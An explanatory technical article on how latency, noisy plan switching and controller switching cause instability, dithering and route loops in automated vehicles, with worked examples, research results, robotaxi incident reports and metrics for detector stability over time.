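Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, worked out how far a car must stay behind the one in front, given its response time. The result is part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules from the company Mobileye. In the worst case they consider, the front car suddenly brakes hard, while the rear car keeps accelerating until its response begins and then brakes only moderately. The minimum safe distance is

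d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b) − w² / (2c)

where v is the rear car's speed, w the front car's speed and ρ the response time. The rear car accelerates by at most a during the response time and then brakes by at least b, and the front car brakes by at most c. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

The table applies the formula to two cars travelling at 20 m/s, with illustrative values of 2 m/s² for a, 4 m/s² for b and 8 m/s² for c.

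| Part of the formula | ρ = 0.6 s | ρ = 1.0 s |
|---|---|---|
| Distance before the rear car responds | 12.4 m | 21.0 m |
| Its braking distance after that | 56.2 m | 60.5 m |
| Minus the front car's braking distance | −25.0 m | −25.0 m |
| Minimum safe distance | 43.5 m | 56.5 m |

With the extra 0.4 seconds, the car needs 13 more metres. It would cover only 8 metres in that time at its original speed. The rest comes mainly from the speed it may gain before it brakes.

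*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the rules of that name, defines ρ as the maximum time the rear vehicle might take to start braking. If a system keeps the distance calculated for a ρ of 0.6 seconds but sometimes takes 1.0 second to start braking, it is 13 metres too close on those occasions, and the proof that it can't hit the car ahead no longer applies.

However, the fastest detector is not always the safest. In an example from Gog and colleagues, a slow, accurate detector could recognise a pedestrian from 72 metres away, while a fast detector could do so only from 40 metres. At 7 metres per second, the car needed 11.1 metres to stop with the slow detector and 7.7 with the fast one, so only the fast detector would let it stop in time for a pedestrian who appeared 10 metres ahead. At 17 metres per second, the car needed 43 metres to stop even with the fast detector,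 which was more than that detector's 40-metre range.

### Correct parts, unstable loop

A delay in a single braking action uses up distance once, but when a car continuously corrects its course, each late correction also changes the error that later corrections have to deal with.

Suppose a car steers back toward the centre of its lane, and u is its distance from the centre. The controller moves the car back at a speed of k times the distance it measures. Without delay, u shrinks smoothly to zero. If the measurement is τ seconds old, the rule becomes

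rate of change of u at time t = −k × u(t − τ)

The behaviour depends only on the product kτ. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) lists the cases for k = 1, and measuring time in units of 1/k extends them to any k.

| kτ | Behaviour of the car |
|---|---|
| Up to 1/e (0.37) | Returns to the centre without overshooting |
| Between 1/e and π/2 | Overshoots, but each swing is smaller than the last |
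| Exactly π/2 (1.57) | Can keep swinging by the same amount |
| Above π/2 | Swings further each time |

The limit of π/2 corresponds to a delay of a quarter of a cycle. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate such a lag with a wave that repeats every 10 seconds and arrives 2.5 seconds late. With this lag, the car's controller receives the measurement of the largest deviation just as the car crosses the centre. It therefore steers hardest when it should stop steering, and pushes the car out to the other side.

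If the swing has size A, the controller moves the car across the centre at speed kA. A regular swing with frequency ω crosses the centre at speed ωA, so ω must equal k. The critical delay τ is a quarter of a cycle, π/(2ω), so τ = π/(2k), or kτ = π/2. *A Delayed Generalized Lotka–Volterra Model for Threshold Instability and Structural Recognition* (2026) proves the same limit for a correction of any strength and notes that delay alone causes the instability.

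Suppose k is 2 per second, and the car has been travelling 0.5 metres to the right of centre when the controller switches on. With the 0.6-second latency from the budget above, kτ is 1.2. The car swings to 0.35 metres left of centre, then to 0.23 metres right, and then settles.

Then a team adds a filter to remove flicker from the lane measurement, and the latency rises to 1.0 second. Treating the filter as a pure delay is a simplification, because a real filter also weakens fast changes. For the first second, the controller still receives the old deviation of 0.5 metres and steers left at 1 metre per second. The car passes the centre after half a second, but the measurement shows this only a second later, when the car is 0.75 metres to the left. The next swings reach 1.04 metres to the right and 1.44 metres to the left. A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.6-metre lane has 0.9 metres on each side,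 so it leaves its lane after about three seconds.

Every component in this example works correctly. The lane measurement is exact for the moment of the image, the controller follows its rule, the steering carries out each command, and the planner never switches between plans. A failure table could include a row for "lane position arrives late", but the severity of that failure depends on the controller. The delay limit is 0.79 seconds with k = 2 and 1.57 seconds with k = 1. A team can restore stability by making the corrections gentler, but the car then returns to its lane more slowly. A real car also takes time to turn its wheels and change direction, which usually lowers the limit.

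### Scoring a detector against the present

Ordinary detection scores ignore latency because they compare each output with the image it came from. In *Towards Streaming Perception*, Li, Wang and Ramanan (2020) instead took the detector's most recent finished output at every frame of a recorded video and compared it with the objects' positions at that moment. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) gives an example in which a slow detector's result for frame 1 is scored against frame 3, and frame 2 never gets a result.

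The researchers labelled street videos at 30 frames a second. An accurate detector that took 0.7 seconds per image, or about 21 frames, had an average precision of 38.0 under the ordinary method and 6.2 under the new one. A detector fast enough to finish within one frame did no better, at 6.0, because it worked on a much smaller version of each image and missed too much. The researchers then recovered part of the loss step by step.

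| Setup | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Best single detector, 57 milliseconds per image | 12.0 |
| Also choosing which frames to process | 13.0 |
| Also tracking objects and predicting their motion | 16.7 |
| Also switching to a slower, more accurate setting (93 ms) | 17.8 |
| Also unlimited graphics processors, in simulation | 20.3 |

Choosing frames sometimes meant leaving the processor idle, because waiting for a new image can be better than starting on one that is about to go out of date.

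These results were measured on a 2017 graphics processor, and detectors now run much faster. The scores also exaggerate the danger because average precision requires a box to overlap the object closely, so a small shift makes a distant car count as a miss even if the planner would react in the same way. The test was open-loop, so a late output had no effect on what happened next.

### When the delay varies

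A latency budget with one number per stage leaves out the slow cases. Gog and colleagues tested several trackers in a driving simulator and found that each took longer as the number of road users increased. They also analysed data from Apollo, Baidu's driving system, and found that the time to find traffic lights depended on how many were in view. In the slowest 1 percent of cases, perception took at least 3.3 times its average.

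With an average of 0.1 seconds and ten frames a second, about one frame every ten seconds would take 0.33 seconds or more. These slow frames probably come together, at the places where a pedestrian is most likely to step out, because crowded scenes last for several seconds. A tracker could fill in most of them if they were spread evenly. Gog and colleagues also noted that slow processing keeps the computer busy and forces it to drop sensor data.

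The classical remedy is to plan for the longest possible computing time. According to *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, this is difficult on modern processors because features such as caches make computing times vary widely, with rare but very long delays. Reserving enough time for the worst case also leaves processors idle much of the time.

*Pylot* (Gog, Kalra and colleagues, 2021) is an open-source driving stack for studying how latency and accuracy affect driving. The group's later system, D3, gave this stack deadlines that change with the situation. The software estimates the car's stopping distance and how close other road users would be once it stopped. If time is short, the software sets an earlier deadline and uses a faster, less accurate detector. If a component still misses its deadline, the next component starts with a partial or earlier result.

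They tested four ways of running the stack on 50 kilometres of difficult simulated driving.

| Way of running the stack | Collisions |
|---|---|
| Fixed intervals based on the longest computing times | 78 |
| Each component starts when its input arrives | 36 |
| Best fixed deadline | 34 |
| Deadline that changes with the situation | 25 |

The reported 68 percent reduction compares the first row with the last. Most of it came from giving up the worst-case intervals. Varying the deadline accounts only for the drop from 34 to 25, and with counts this small, part of that could be chance.

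Averages can mislead. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) compared two versions of a driving model in a real-time simulation. At the same number of frames per second, the version with naturally varying computing times drove clearly worse than the one with a fixed rate. Reporting only the median can also make a system look faster when its mean latency has risen. *ROSE-Drive* (2026) describes a method that avoids running a large driving model at every step. For one model, the median latency fell from 171 to 107 milliseconds while the mean rose from 139 to 155, partly because of occasional slow updates.

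### Slow models in a moving world

Latency has become more important again because many recent driving systems include vision-language models, which are large networks that process both images and text. Common tests can hide the problem. Bench2Drive, a set of 220 routes in the driving simulator CARLA, normally pauses the simulation until the model answers. *Unifying Language-Action Understanding and Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports two versions of a model, with latencies of 361 and 48 milliseconds. Their Bench2Drive driving scores, which combine route completion with penalties for violations, were almost the same, at 90.66 and 91.01. At 20 metres per second, a real car would travel about 6 metres further while waiting for the slower version than for the faster one.

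Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SWIFT*, let the simulated world continue during the delay, with the car following its earlier commands.

| Added delay | Driving score | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 56% |
| 0.1 s | 75.6 | 52% |
| 0.5 s | 50.2 | 17% |
| 1.0 s | 11.3 | 1% |

The model was the same in every row, but a longer delay also meant fewer decisions per second, so the test doesn't separate the effect of old information from that of infrequent control. The effect varies between models. In the real-time simulation in *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm*, going from 1 to 20 frames a second raised the driving score by only 20 percent, and a model that drove faster was more sensitive to latency.

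*Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2026) includes an additional control and comes closer to isolating the effect of fresh information. It starts from LMDrive, a driving model with 7 billion parameters that is too slow for the simulator's 50-millisecond steps, so it runs at every second step and repeats its last command in between. The paper adds a small network that combines the large model's stored results with the newest image to give a new command at every step.

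The average share of the route completed rose from 37 to 94 percent. The same small network still reached 82 percent when it ran only at every second step, so most of the gain came from the network rather than from fresher commands. Commands at every step did reduce red-light violations from 10.4 to 6.9 per kilometre. But although the full system completed more of the route than the original, it hit other vehicles more often, 11.2 times per kilometre instead of 3.2.

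*DrivingBench* had four general-purpose models steer a Corolla through a 127-metre course of cones in a parking lot, with a safety driver ready to brake. The car kept following the current command while the model computed the next one. The median time a model took to give a command ranged from 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By the time Astra's command took effect, the car had typically moved about 4 metres since the last image, but at 20 metres per second it would have moved almost 100 metres.

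Only Astra finished the course, on its second attempt. Eight of the eleven attempts ended at the first turn, where the models mostly misjudged which side of a row of cones to drive on. Latency was therefore not the main obstacle, but it did contribute to some failures. Fable's best attempt ended after it ordered a gentle right turn 20 seconds after its last image, when the car needed a much sharper one.

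A test during development shows how a delay can invalidate a correct output. In an early version, the model chose a path and separate software followed it. The car moved 2.4 metres while the model was planning, and the software then rejected a valid turn because the steering no longer matched the start of the path. Ramabadran and colleagues tried moving the path to the car's current position, but found this only hid the delay. In the final version, they gave the model the age of each image.

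### Can prediction make up for the delay?

If a system has the age of its information, it can calculate what has happened since. In the lane example, the controller has steered left at 1 metre per second for the past second, so it can subtract 1 metre from the measured 0.5 metres to the right and calculate that the car is now 0.5 metres to the left. With an exact model of the car and the correct delay, the loop behaves as if its measurements were current, and the growing swings disappear.

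Other road users are harder to predict, but predicting their motion still helps. In streaming tests by Li and colleagues, it gave the largest single improvement after the choice of detector. They argued that perception has to predict anyway, because no system can finish processing an image at the moment it arrives.

The correction fails if the assumed delay is wrong. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* describes a detector that outputs the boxes for the next frame. *DaDe* (2022) points out that this detector can collapse when processing takes longer than one frame, because it can't predict any further ahead. *MTD* (2023) therefore estimates the current delay and chooses among outputs for different times. But it has to estimate the delay before it finishes processing the frame, and estimating the delay is hardest when a scene suddenly becomes crowded.

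Prediction also depends on an accurate velocity estimate, which flicker can prevent. After three detections, the typical velocity error is 0.7 metres per second, so a prediction over 0.6 seconds is off by about 0.4 metres. If the tracker has just lost the object's history, it has no velocity to use.

Learned prediction can also compensate for only a limited delay. SWIFT uses a large network that takes almost a second to update its picture of the scene, and a small one that adds the current camera images to every decision. Wang and colleagues trained the large network to anticipate the next two seconds. On recorded drives, the planning score stayed within 0.2 points of 90.9 as long as the large network's information was no more than 1.5 seconds old, and fell to 89.4 at 2 seconds. Without the current images, it fell to 83.8. The prediction worked because it only had to make up for the large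 network's delay. When the researchers delayed the final commands in the simulator, the same design lost most of its driving score.

In one of the D3 tests, a person stepped out from behind a truck, and the car hit the person at a lower speed when it had shorter deadlines. A more accurate forecast from earlier images would not have helped, because the truck hid the person in all of them. A car can prepare for such a case only by responding faster or by passing the truck slowly enough to stop in time even at its full latency.

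## Why do automated vehicles dither or drive in circles?

Late measurements can make a car weave even if the planner never changes its plan. Even when measurements arrive on time, a planner that switches between about equally good plans can make the car go back and forth. This behaviour occurs on three time scales, with different mechanisms.

| Time scale | Example | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Several times a second | The steering wheel or the brakes twitch | Noise in the estimates changes the commands from one decision to the next |
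| Every few seconds | The car pulls out to pass a parked van, returns to its lane and pulls out again | Two manoeuvres are nearly equal, two control modes work against each other, or another vehicle reacts |
| Every minute or so | The car circles a block or a car park | The car returns to the same place with no record of what failed there, so the software computes the same route again |

### Two plans that cost nearly the same

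A planner often gives each option a cost that combines risk, travel time and comfort, and picks the cheapest. Suppose passing an obstacle on the left costs 10.0 and passing it on the right costs 10.2. Each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the planner decides ten times a second. This illustrative calculation shows how often its choice changes:

1. The true difference is 0.2. The error in the estimated difference has a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42.
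2. The right side therefore looks cheaper in 32 percent of decisions, although it is the worse choice.
3. Two successive decisions differ with a probability of 2 × 0.32 × 0.68 = 0.43, so the choice changes about four times a second.

A car can't follow four changes of plan a second, so it ends up between the two plans. If one plan moves the car left at 1 metre per second and the other moves it right at the same speed, the car drifts left at an average of 0.36 metres per second. It then takes 2.8 seconds instead of one to move one metre aside, and at 50 km/h it travels 38 metres forward in that time instead of 14. Either plan alone might have avoided an obstacle that the car hits when it mixes the two.

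*SanD-Planner* (2026) reports collisions of this kind for a robot whose learned planner proposes several paths at every step. When the researchers removed information about its previous plan, the robot often collided near symmetrical obstacles such as pillars. In one example, it alternated between the two ways around the obstacle before hitting it.

A near tie can also reverse without sensor noise. In *The Irrational Machine*, Howard (2025) describes a simulated robot on a grid that changes its first step although nothing around it has changed. Possible causes include rounding errors, the order in which the software stores equal options, and two planning programs that return different first steps.

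### What hysteresis costs

The usual remedy is hysteresis, which here means that the planner switches only when the other plan looks better by at least 1.0. The errors then have to add up to at least 1.2 before the planner leaves the better plan, which happens in 0.23 percent of decisions, or about once every 43 seconds. Leaving the worse plan takes an error of only 0.8, which happens about once every 3.4 seconds. On average, the planner switches about once every 23 seconds instead of four times a second.

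The drawback is that the planner responds late when the other plan really has become better. The table gives the average time until the planner switches, counting the first decision as 0.1 seconds.

| True advantage of the other plan | Without a margin | With a margin of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.15 s | 3.4 s |
| 0.5 | 0.11 s | 0.84 s |
| 1.0 | 0.10 s | 0.20 s |
| 2.0 | 0.10 s | 0.10 s |

A sudden large change, such as a pedestrian stepping into the chosen path, exceeds the margin immediately. The delay is longest when the advantage is small, but a small advantage can still matter if it is growing. At 50 km/h, the car travels nearly 12 metres in 0.84 seconds, and it may need that distance for the manoeuvre. Howard therefore suggests combining a margin and short commitments with overrides.

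The right margin also depends on the noise. If rain doubles the error of each cost estimate to 0.6, the same margin of 1.0 lets the planner switch plans about once a second. The calculation also assumes a new error at each decision. If the detector instead mislabels a parked van for two seconds, the planner switches less often but holds the wrong plan for longer. Hysteresis can't correct such an error, and it may delay the return to the better plan once the label is right again.

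### Two stable modes, one unstable car

Some systems switch between controllers as well as between plans. Even if every controller is stable on its own, some patterns of switching can make deviations grow without limit. *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Hespanha and Morse, 1999) starts from this known problem.

An illustrative example shows how. A car has a sharp controller for avoiding obstacles and a gentle one for cruising. Both steer it back toward its planned path. If u is the distance from the path in metres, the sideways acceleration is

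−k × u − 0.2 × sideways speed

where k is 4 for the sharp controller and 1 for the gentle one. Used alone, the sharp controller makes each swing across the path 15 percent smaller than the one before, and the gentle one makes it 27 percent smaller.

Now suppose the sharp controller is active whenever the car moves toward the path, and the gentle one whenever it moves away. The sharp controller brings the car to the path at high sideways speed, and the gentle controller then takes a long time to stop the sideways motion. Each swing is about 1.6 times as large as the last. A deviation of 0.3 metres grows to 0.5, 0.8 and then 1.2 metres in about seven seconds, so a car with 0.9 metres of space on each side leaves its lane.

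A minimum dwell time prevents this by making the system stay in each mode for a while before it may switch again. *Stabilizing switching signals* (2013) explains that this wait gives the energy added by a switch time to dissipate. "Energy" here means a number that combines the errors in position and speed and always falls while a mode is active. Each mode has its own formula for this number, so the value can rise when the system switches.

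Hespanha and Morse's analysis uses two quantities. A switch multiplies the energy by at most μ, and between switches the energy falls at least as fast as e^(−2λt), where t is the time since the last switch. The energy therefore shrinks over each period if the dwell time τ satisfies

μ × e^(−2λτ) < 1, or τ > ln μ / (2λ)

In the example, λ is 0.1 per second and μ is about 2, so a dwell time of 3.5 seconds is enough for the deviation to decay to zero, whatever pattern the switching follows.

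Hespanha and Morse proved that the switching only has to be slow on average. In any period of length T, the system may switch at most N₀ + T/τ times, where N₀ allows short bursts. With τ = 4 seconds and N₀ = 3, for example, it may switch up to eight times in 20 seconds.

The guarantee covers only stability, and it requires every mode to be stable by itself. It doesn't ensure that the active mode is the right one or that the car avoids obstacles. A dwell time also limits only how often the system can switch. If the planner in the cost example had to keep each plan for two seconds, it would still switch about every 2.1 seconds, because the other plan soon appears to have the lower cost by chance.

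Forced waiting can be dangerous. Hespanha and Morse noted that in nonlinear systems, a fixed dwell time may keep an unsuitable controller active while the deviation grows without limit. Designers of such systems therefore mostly used hysteresis, which allows an immediate switch if the evidence is strong enough. Hespanha and Morse also showed that a suitable hysteresis rule keeps switching infrequent on average, even with bounded noise and disturbances.

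### Vehicles that react to each other

Two vehicles can oscillate even if both have perfect sensors and no noise. *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* (van den Berg, Lin and Manocha, 2008) analysed a common method of avoiding collisions. At each step, a robot works out which velocities would lead to a collision if the other robot kept its present velocity. It then picks a velocity that avoids collision under that assumption, preferably one that leads straight to its goal.

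Suppose two robots approach head-on and need a relative sideways speed of 0.4 metres per second to pass each other.

1. Both robots are going straight, so each calculates that it has to move aside at 0.4 metres per second. Both do so.
2. Each robot now measures that the other is moving aside at 0.4 metres per second. That is enough for both, so each goes straight again.
3. The robots are back on a collision course, and the cycle repeats.

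Each decision would be correct if the other robot didn't react. To prevent the oscillation, each robot makes only half of the correction. It takes the average of its current velocity and one that would avoid the collision, so both move aside at 0.2 metres per second. If either went straight again, their relative sideways speed would be too low to avoid a collision, so both keep their new course. Van den Berg and colleagues proved that this method prevents collisions and this kind of oscillation if two robots each choose the permitted velocity closest to their current one. That choice also makes them pass on the same side, which prevents the "reciprocal dance" of two people in a corridor who keep stepping the same way.

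The robots don't need to communicate, but both have to follow the rule. The shares of the correction can be unequal, such as 30 and 70 percent, as long as they add up to 100 percent. If each robot takes only 30 percent because it expects the other to do more, they may collide. Snape, van den Berg and colleagues developed the approach in *Independent Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots with Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles* for robots that sense their surroundings and act without central coordination. On a public road, a car can't know what share human drivers or other companies' software will take.

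When several identical vehicles meet where only one can pass, avoiding each other may not be enough, because each can keep yielding to the rest. Something has to break the symmetry, such as a rule about which vehicle goes first.

### When no move looks safe

A planner can also freeze when it rejects every option except standing still. Howard calls this paralysis and gives several possible causes. The safety margins may be so wide that they rule out every first step, or a small penalty for committing to a plan may make waiting look slightly better at each decision.

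Cautious predictions can have the same effect. Suppose a car has to cross a square where people stand 6 metres apart, and its software allows for each person walking in any direction at 1.5 metres per second. After two seconds, the areas they could reach touch each other, and no path between them is certain to stay free. The car waits, and each new calculation gives the same result until the people leave. Most of them would step aside for a slow car. A planner that accounts for this can find a way through, but it then depends on people reacting as expected.

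Traffic rules can also leave a car with no legal option. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) gives an example from Waymo, Google's robotaxi subsidiary. A car behind a stopped delivery truck is forbidden both to cross the double yellow line and to obstruct traffic. Waymo told the newspaper that overly passive cars become disruptive and that its decisions involve trade-offs.

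### Loops that need no noise

A route loop can occur even in a system that always makes the same decision in the same situation. In one of Howard's examples, a robot always moves to the neighbouring cell with the lowest cost. It starts in cell A, which has a cost of 0.1. Cell B has a cost of 0.3 and A's other two neighbours have costs of 0.9, so the robot moves to B. B's neighbours are A and two cells with costs of 0.4, so the robot moves back to A. It repeats these two moves forever, even though the cost estimates never change. A small penalty for undoing the last move breaks the loop.

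A car could circle a block for a similar reason. The route planner might direct it to an exit that the driving planner rejects because of a traffic cone. If the route planner does not record the rejection, it sends the car around the block to the same exit, where the driving planner rejects the exit again. The system needs to record the failed attempt, or request help from a person after a set number of laps. A margin for switching would not help, since the system already sticks to its plan.

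### Planners that reuse their last plan

Many recent driving systems use an end-to-end planner, a learned network that turns camera images directly into a planned path. Some of these networks propose several paths in each frame, and the system follows the highest-scoring one. A different path can score highest in the next frame, as in the cost example.

*Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a planner named MomAD. Its network proposes 18 paths, six each for turning left, turning right and going straight. MomAD selects the path whose largest gap from the previous plan is smallest. It then combines the information behind this path with information stored from the previous frame, generates a new set of paths and follows the one with the highest score, which can still differ from the previous plan.

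The researchers introduced Trajectory Prediction Consistency (TPC) to measure the effect. TPC is the distance in metres between the current plan and the previous one over the time that both cover, so a lower value means closer agreement. The researchers compared MomAD with SparseDrive, an earlier planner that proposes several paths but doesn't match them to the previous plan. The first four rows of the table come from open-loop tests on nuScenes with six-second plans. The last row comes from Bench2Drive, a closed-loop simulator test.

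| Measure | SparseDrive | MomAD |
|---|---|---|
| TPC, all scenes | 1.99 m | 1.61 m |
| TPC, turns only | 2.90 m | 1.93 m |
| Collision rate, all scenes | 2.33% | 2.13% |
| Collision rate, turns only | 2.57% | 2.31% |
| Routes completed successfully | 16.7% | 18.1% |

The plans became clearly more consistent, especially in turns. The evidence for greater safety is weaker. The collision rate during turns fell from 2.57 to 2.31 percent. This is a drop of 0.26 percentage points, or about 10 percent, although the paper's abstract reports a 26 percent reduction. The difference corresponds to about two of the 680 samples in the turning set. Over all scenes, with plans of up to three seconds, the average collision rate was 0.09 percent for MomAD and 0.08 percent for SparseDrive. In the simulator, the gain was about 3 of 220 routes.

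Later work found that old plans can also do harm. *Not All History Helps* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows a nuScenes scene in which MomAD's plan is accurate for the first three seconds, then follows an outdated assumption from the earlier plan and ends in the space that another vehicle will occupy at six seconds. The researchers explain that a stored plan contains the errors and assumptions from when the system made it, and becomes unreliable when the car brakes, stops or starts again. Their own planner learns how much weight to give the last plan, and it worked better with one stored frame than with two or four.

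In *MomADv2*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared ways of using old plans in otherwise similar planners. The table gives the average collision rate over one to six seconds on nuScenes.

| Use of earlier plans | Collision rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.92% |
| All available plans, without selection | 1.01% |
| Only plans made for the same driving command | 0.89% |
| Full selection | 0.76% |

The full selection also requires the old plan to come from the same uninterrupted sequence and to resemble the current one. Using every old plan was worse than using none. As with hysteresis, keeping a plan helps only while the reasons for it still apply. These differences are small too, and the test was open-loop.

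A planner can improve overall while becoming less consistent from one plan to the next. In *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) more than doubled the number of training scenes for their planner. Its overall score on a difficult benchmark rose from 50.8 to 56.1, but its score for agreement between successive plans in the simulated follow-up scenes fell from 70.6 to 32.3. Rao and colleagues point out that their training judged each plan separately, so it did not reward agreement with the previous plan. *CodeWAM* (2026) instead uses the previous plan as a reference when choosing the next, and the researchers added this step to two existing planners without retraining them. Progress on the TPC measure has been modest over long horizons. *ActWorld-JEPA* (2026) improved on MomAD by 0.15 metres at four seconds but by only 0.01 metres at six.

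### Cases from the road

Robotaxis have behaved in similar ways in public, but published reports rarely include enough data to identify the mechanism. In the summer of 2024, Waymo's cars kept people in San Francisco awake by honking at each other in a car park. *Self-Driving Waymos Keep Honking At Each Other* (Kothari, 2024) reported that the cars had used it as a waiting area since July and honked when they sensed objects or other cars getting too close. According to The Drive, the car park lies between apartment buildings, and empty cars returned there between rides, had to find free spaces, and honked at four in the morning.

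Futurism's *Incessant Honking* describes a video in which some cars tried to get past others that were entering or leaving parking spaces, and all of them slowed to a crawl. Waymo acknowledged that its cars might honk briefly in its car parks, so the honking rule is a reported cause of the noise, which made people lose sleep. The cars may also have kept setting each other off. That is a plausible guess, but a news report in the AI Incident Database says only that they appeared to be reacting to each other's presence.

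In January 2025, news outlets reported that a Waymo had kept circling a car park with a passenger inside. This is a route loop by the definition above, but the behaviour alone doesn't show its cause. A route planner that kept returning to a rejected exit would produce such circles, and so would a fault in the map or in the car's estimate of its position.

Cars have also come to a standstill. InsideEVs reported that three Waymos in San Francisco blocked one another until an apparent company technician moved one of them. This looks like the symmetry problem, in which every vehicle yields to the others, but the report doesn't establish that. Motor1's *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’* describes a woman who waited 50 minutes behind two Waymos at an intersection and finally called the police. The cars may have found no acceptable move or had a technical fault.

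The more dangerous cases of 2026 have a different stated cause. In ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), a passenger said that during a ride on Highway 101 in May, the car drove through the cones of a construction zone and then sped up, and police followed it.

*Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in November Waymo recalled more than 4,400 cars because they could enter closed freeway lanes. NHTSA listed at least eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo updated its software on 6 November, but a few days later three more cars entered lanes closed off with cones. California's regulator attributed the problem to cars failing to recognise and avoid closed lanes. A car with this fault follows the wrong plan steadily, so neither hysteresis nor a dwell time would have helped.

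A second recall covered intersections where a person directs traffic. Hogan reported in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that California had banned the cars from its freeways after a series of incidents, including one in which a car tried to pass a moving police roadblock.

None of these reports attributes a collision to a planner that switched back and forth. The evidence that oscillation can cause a crash comes from calculations and from tests such as *SanD-Planner*'s. On the road, the documented harm from circling and freezing is mostly delay and annoyance, but a car that stands still for 50 minutes could cause a death if it stops where it blocks an ambulance. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarised a CNN investigation that found disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

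## How is stability over time measured?

Two detectors run on the same three-second video of a pedestrian, recorded at ten frames a second. Each misses 10 of the 30 frames, so both have a recall (the share of real objects a detector finds) of 67 percent. One misses every third frame, starting with frame 2, and never loses the pedestrian for more than 0.1 seconds at a time, while the other misses frames 11 to 20 and loses the pedestrian for one second.

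A one-second gap in detection can lead to a collision, as the earlier braking illustration showed, but most trackers can bridge a gap of one frame. A safety metric should therefore score scattered misses better than a continuous block of misses. Several established stability metrics score the block better because they count interruptions and ignore how long each one lasts.

### Missing and jumping boxes

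*On The Stability of Video Detection and Tracking* (Zhang and Wang, 2016) measures a detector's instability as the sum of three errors. It averages each error over all objects and combines the results for different confidence and overlap thresholds.

| Error | Calculation for one object |
|---|---|
| Fragment | f / (t − 1), where t is the number of frames that contain the object and f is how often the detector switches between finding and missing it |
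| Centre position | Standard deviation of (detected centre − labelled centre) / labelled width, plus the same for the vertical direction, divided by height |
| Scale and ratio | Standard deviation of √(detected area / labelled area), plus the standard deviation of the detected width-to-height ratio divided by the labelled one |

The detector with scattered misses switches 20 times, so its fragment error is 20/29, or 0.69. The detector with a single one-second block of misses switches twice and gets 0.07, about a tenth of the error. A detector that never finds the pedestrian gets a perfect score of zero because it never switches.

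The centre-position error has a different weakness, because a standard deviation doesn't depend on the order of the frames. Suppose one box sits 10 percent of the pedestrian's width too far left for 15 frames and then 10 percent too far right for 15, while another alternates between the same two positions every frame for 30 frames. Both have the same centre-position error, but the first jumps once and the second 29 times. For a pedestrian 0.5 metres wide, each jump is 0.1 metres, which looks like a sideways speed of 1 metre per second at ten frames a second.

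Zhang and Wang tested two detectors with several add-ons on 16 videos and found that accuracy correlated relatively weakly with all three stability errors. Smoothing boxes with a simple tracker mainly improved stability. Copying detections into neighbouring frames improved accuracy and reduced the fragment error, but the method also copied them backward in time, which a moving car can't do. Averaging overlapping boxes, instead of keeping only the highest-scoring one, improved both accuracy and stability with almost no extra computation.

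### The wait for the first detection

Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, measured how many frames pass between an object's appearance and its first detection. They noted that average precision can't tell a detector that finds an object in every other frame from one that finds it only in the second half of its appearance. Their metric, average delay, takes four steps:

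1. Set the confidence threshold so that the detector produces a fixed number of false detections per real object. Otherwise, a detector could achieve zero delay by reporting boxes everywhere.
2. Average the delay over all objects, counting any delay above 30 frames as 30. Call the result D.
3. Calculate p = 1 / (D + 1). This is the chance of detection in each frame that would produce such a delay if frames were independent.
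4. Repeat this for six rates of false detections, from 0.1 to 3.2 per real object. Average the values of p and convert back: average delay = 1 / (average p) − 1.

Averaging p gives more weight to short delays. Going from no delay to one frame halves p, while going from 14 frames to 15 lowers it only from 0.067 to 0.063.

The metric showed a drawback of using several frames. One method that combined information across frames raised mean average precision from 0.642 to 0.675 but lengthened the average delay from 9.0 to 10.2 frames. Its confidence in a new object rose slowly, whereas the single-frame detector's confidence fluctuated and crossed the threshold sooner.

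Both detectors in the 30-frame example find the pedestrian in the first frame, so their delay is zero. If the block of misses came at the start, the delay would be ten frames. Average delay measures only misses at the start of a track, not later gaps. The limit of 30 frames also hides the worst cases. For one detector, about 10 percent of objects took more than 100 frames to detect, nearly twice as many as if misses were independent from frame to frame. The objects with the longest delays were small, blurred or partly hidden.

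### One score for a stable box

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, compared two detections of the same object half a second apart. Their Stability Index for such a pair is

SI = C × (L + E + H) / 3

C measures how steady the confidence score is. It equals 1 − |c₁ − c₂| / r, with a minimum of zero, where c₁ and c₂ are the two scores and r is roughly the detector's range of scores. L, E and H are the overlaps (IoU) between the two boxes when only their location, only their size (extent) or only their heading differs. H is zero if the headings differ by 45 degrees or more. Before computing these overlaps, the researchers express each box relative to the labelled box in its own frame, so that the object's real movement doesn't count as instability.

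Suppose the score drops from 0.9 to 0.6 and r is 0.9, so C is 0.67. If L, E and H are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7, their average is 0.8, and the index is 0.53.

A pair of frames scores zero if the detector misses the object in either frame. Thirty frames contain 25 pairs that are five frames apart. The detector with scattered misses finds the pedestrian in both frames of 9 pairs, and the detector with the one-second gap does so in 10. If the boxes are otherwise perfect, the two detectors score 0.36 and 0.40. The index barely distinguishes them, and it is slightly higher for the detector with the one-second gap.

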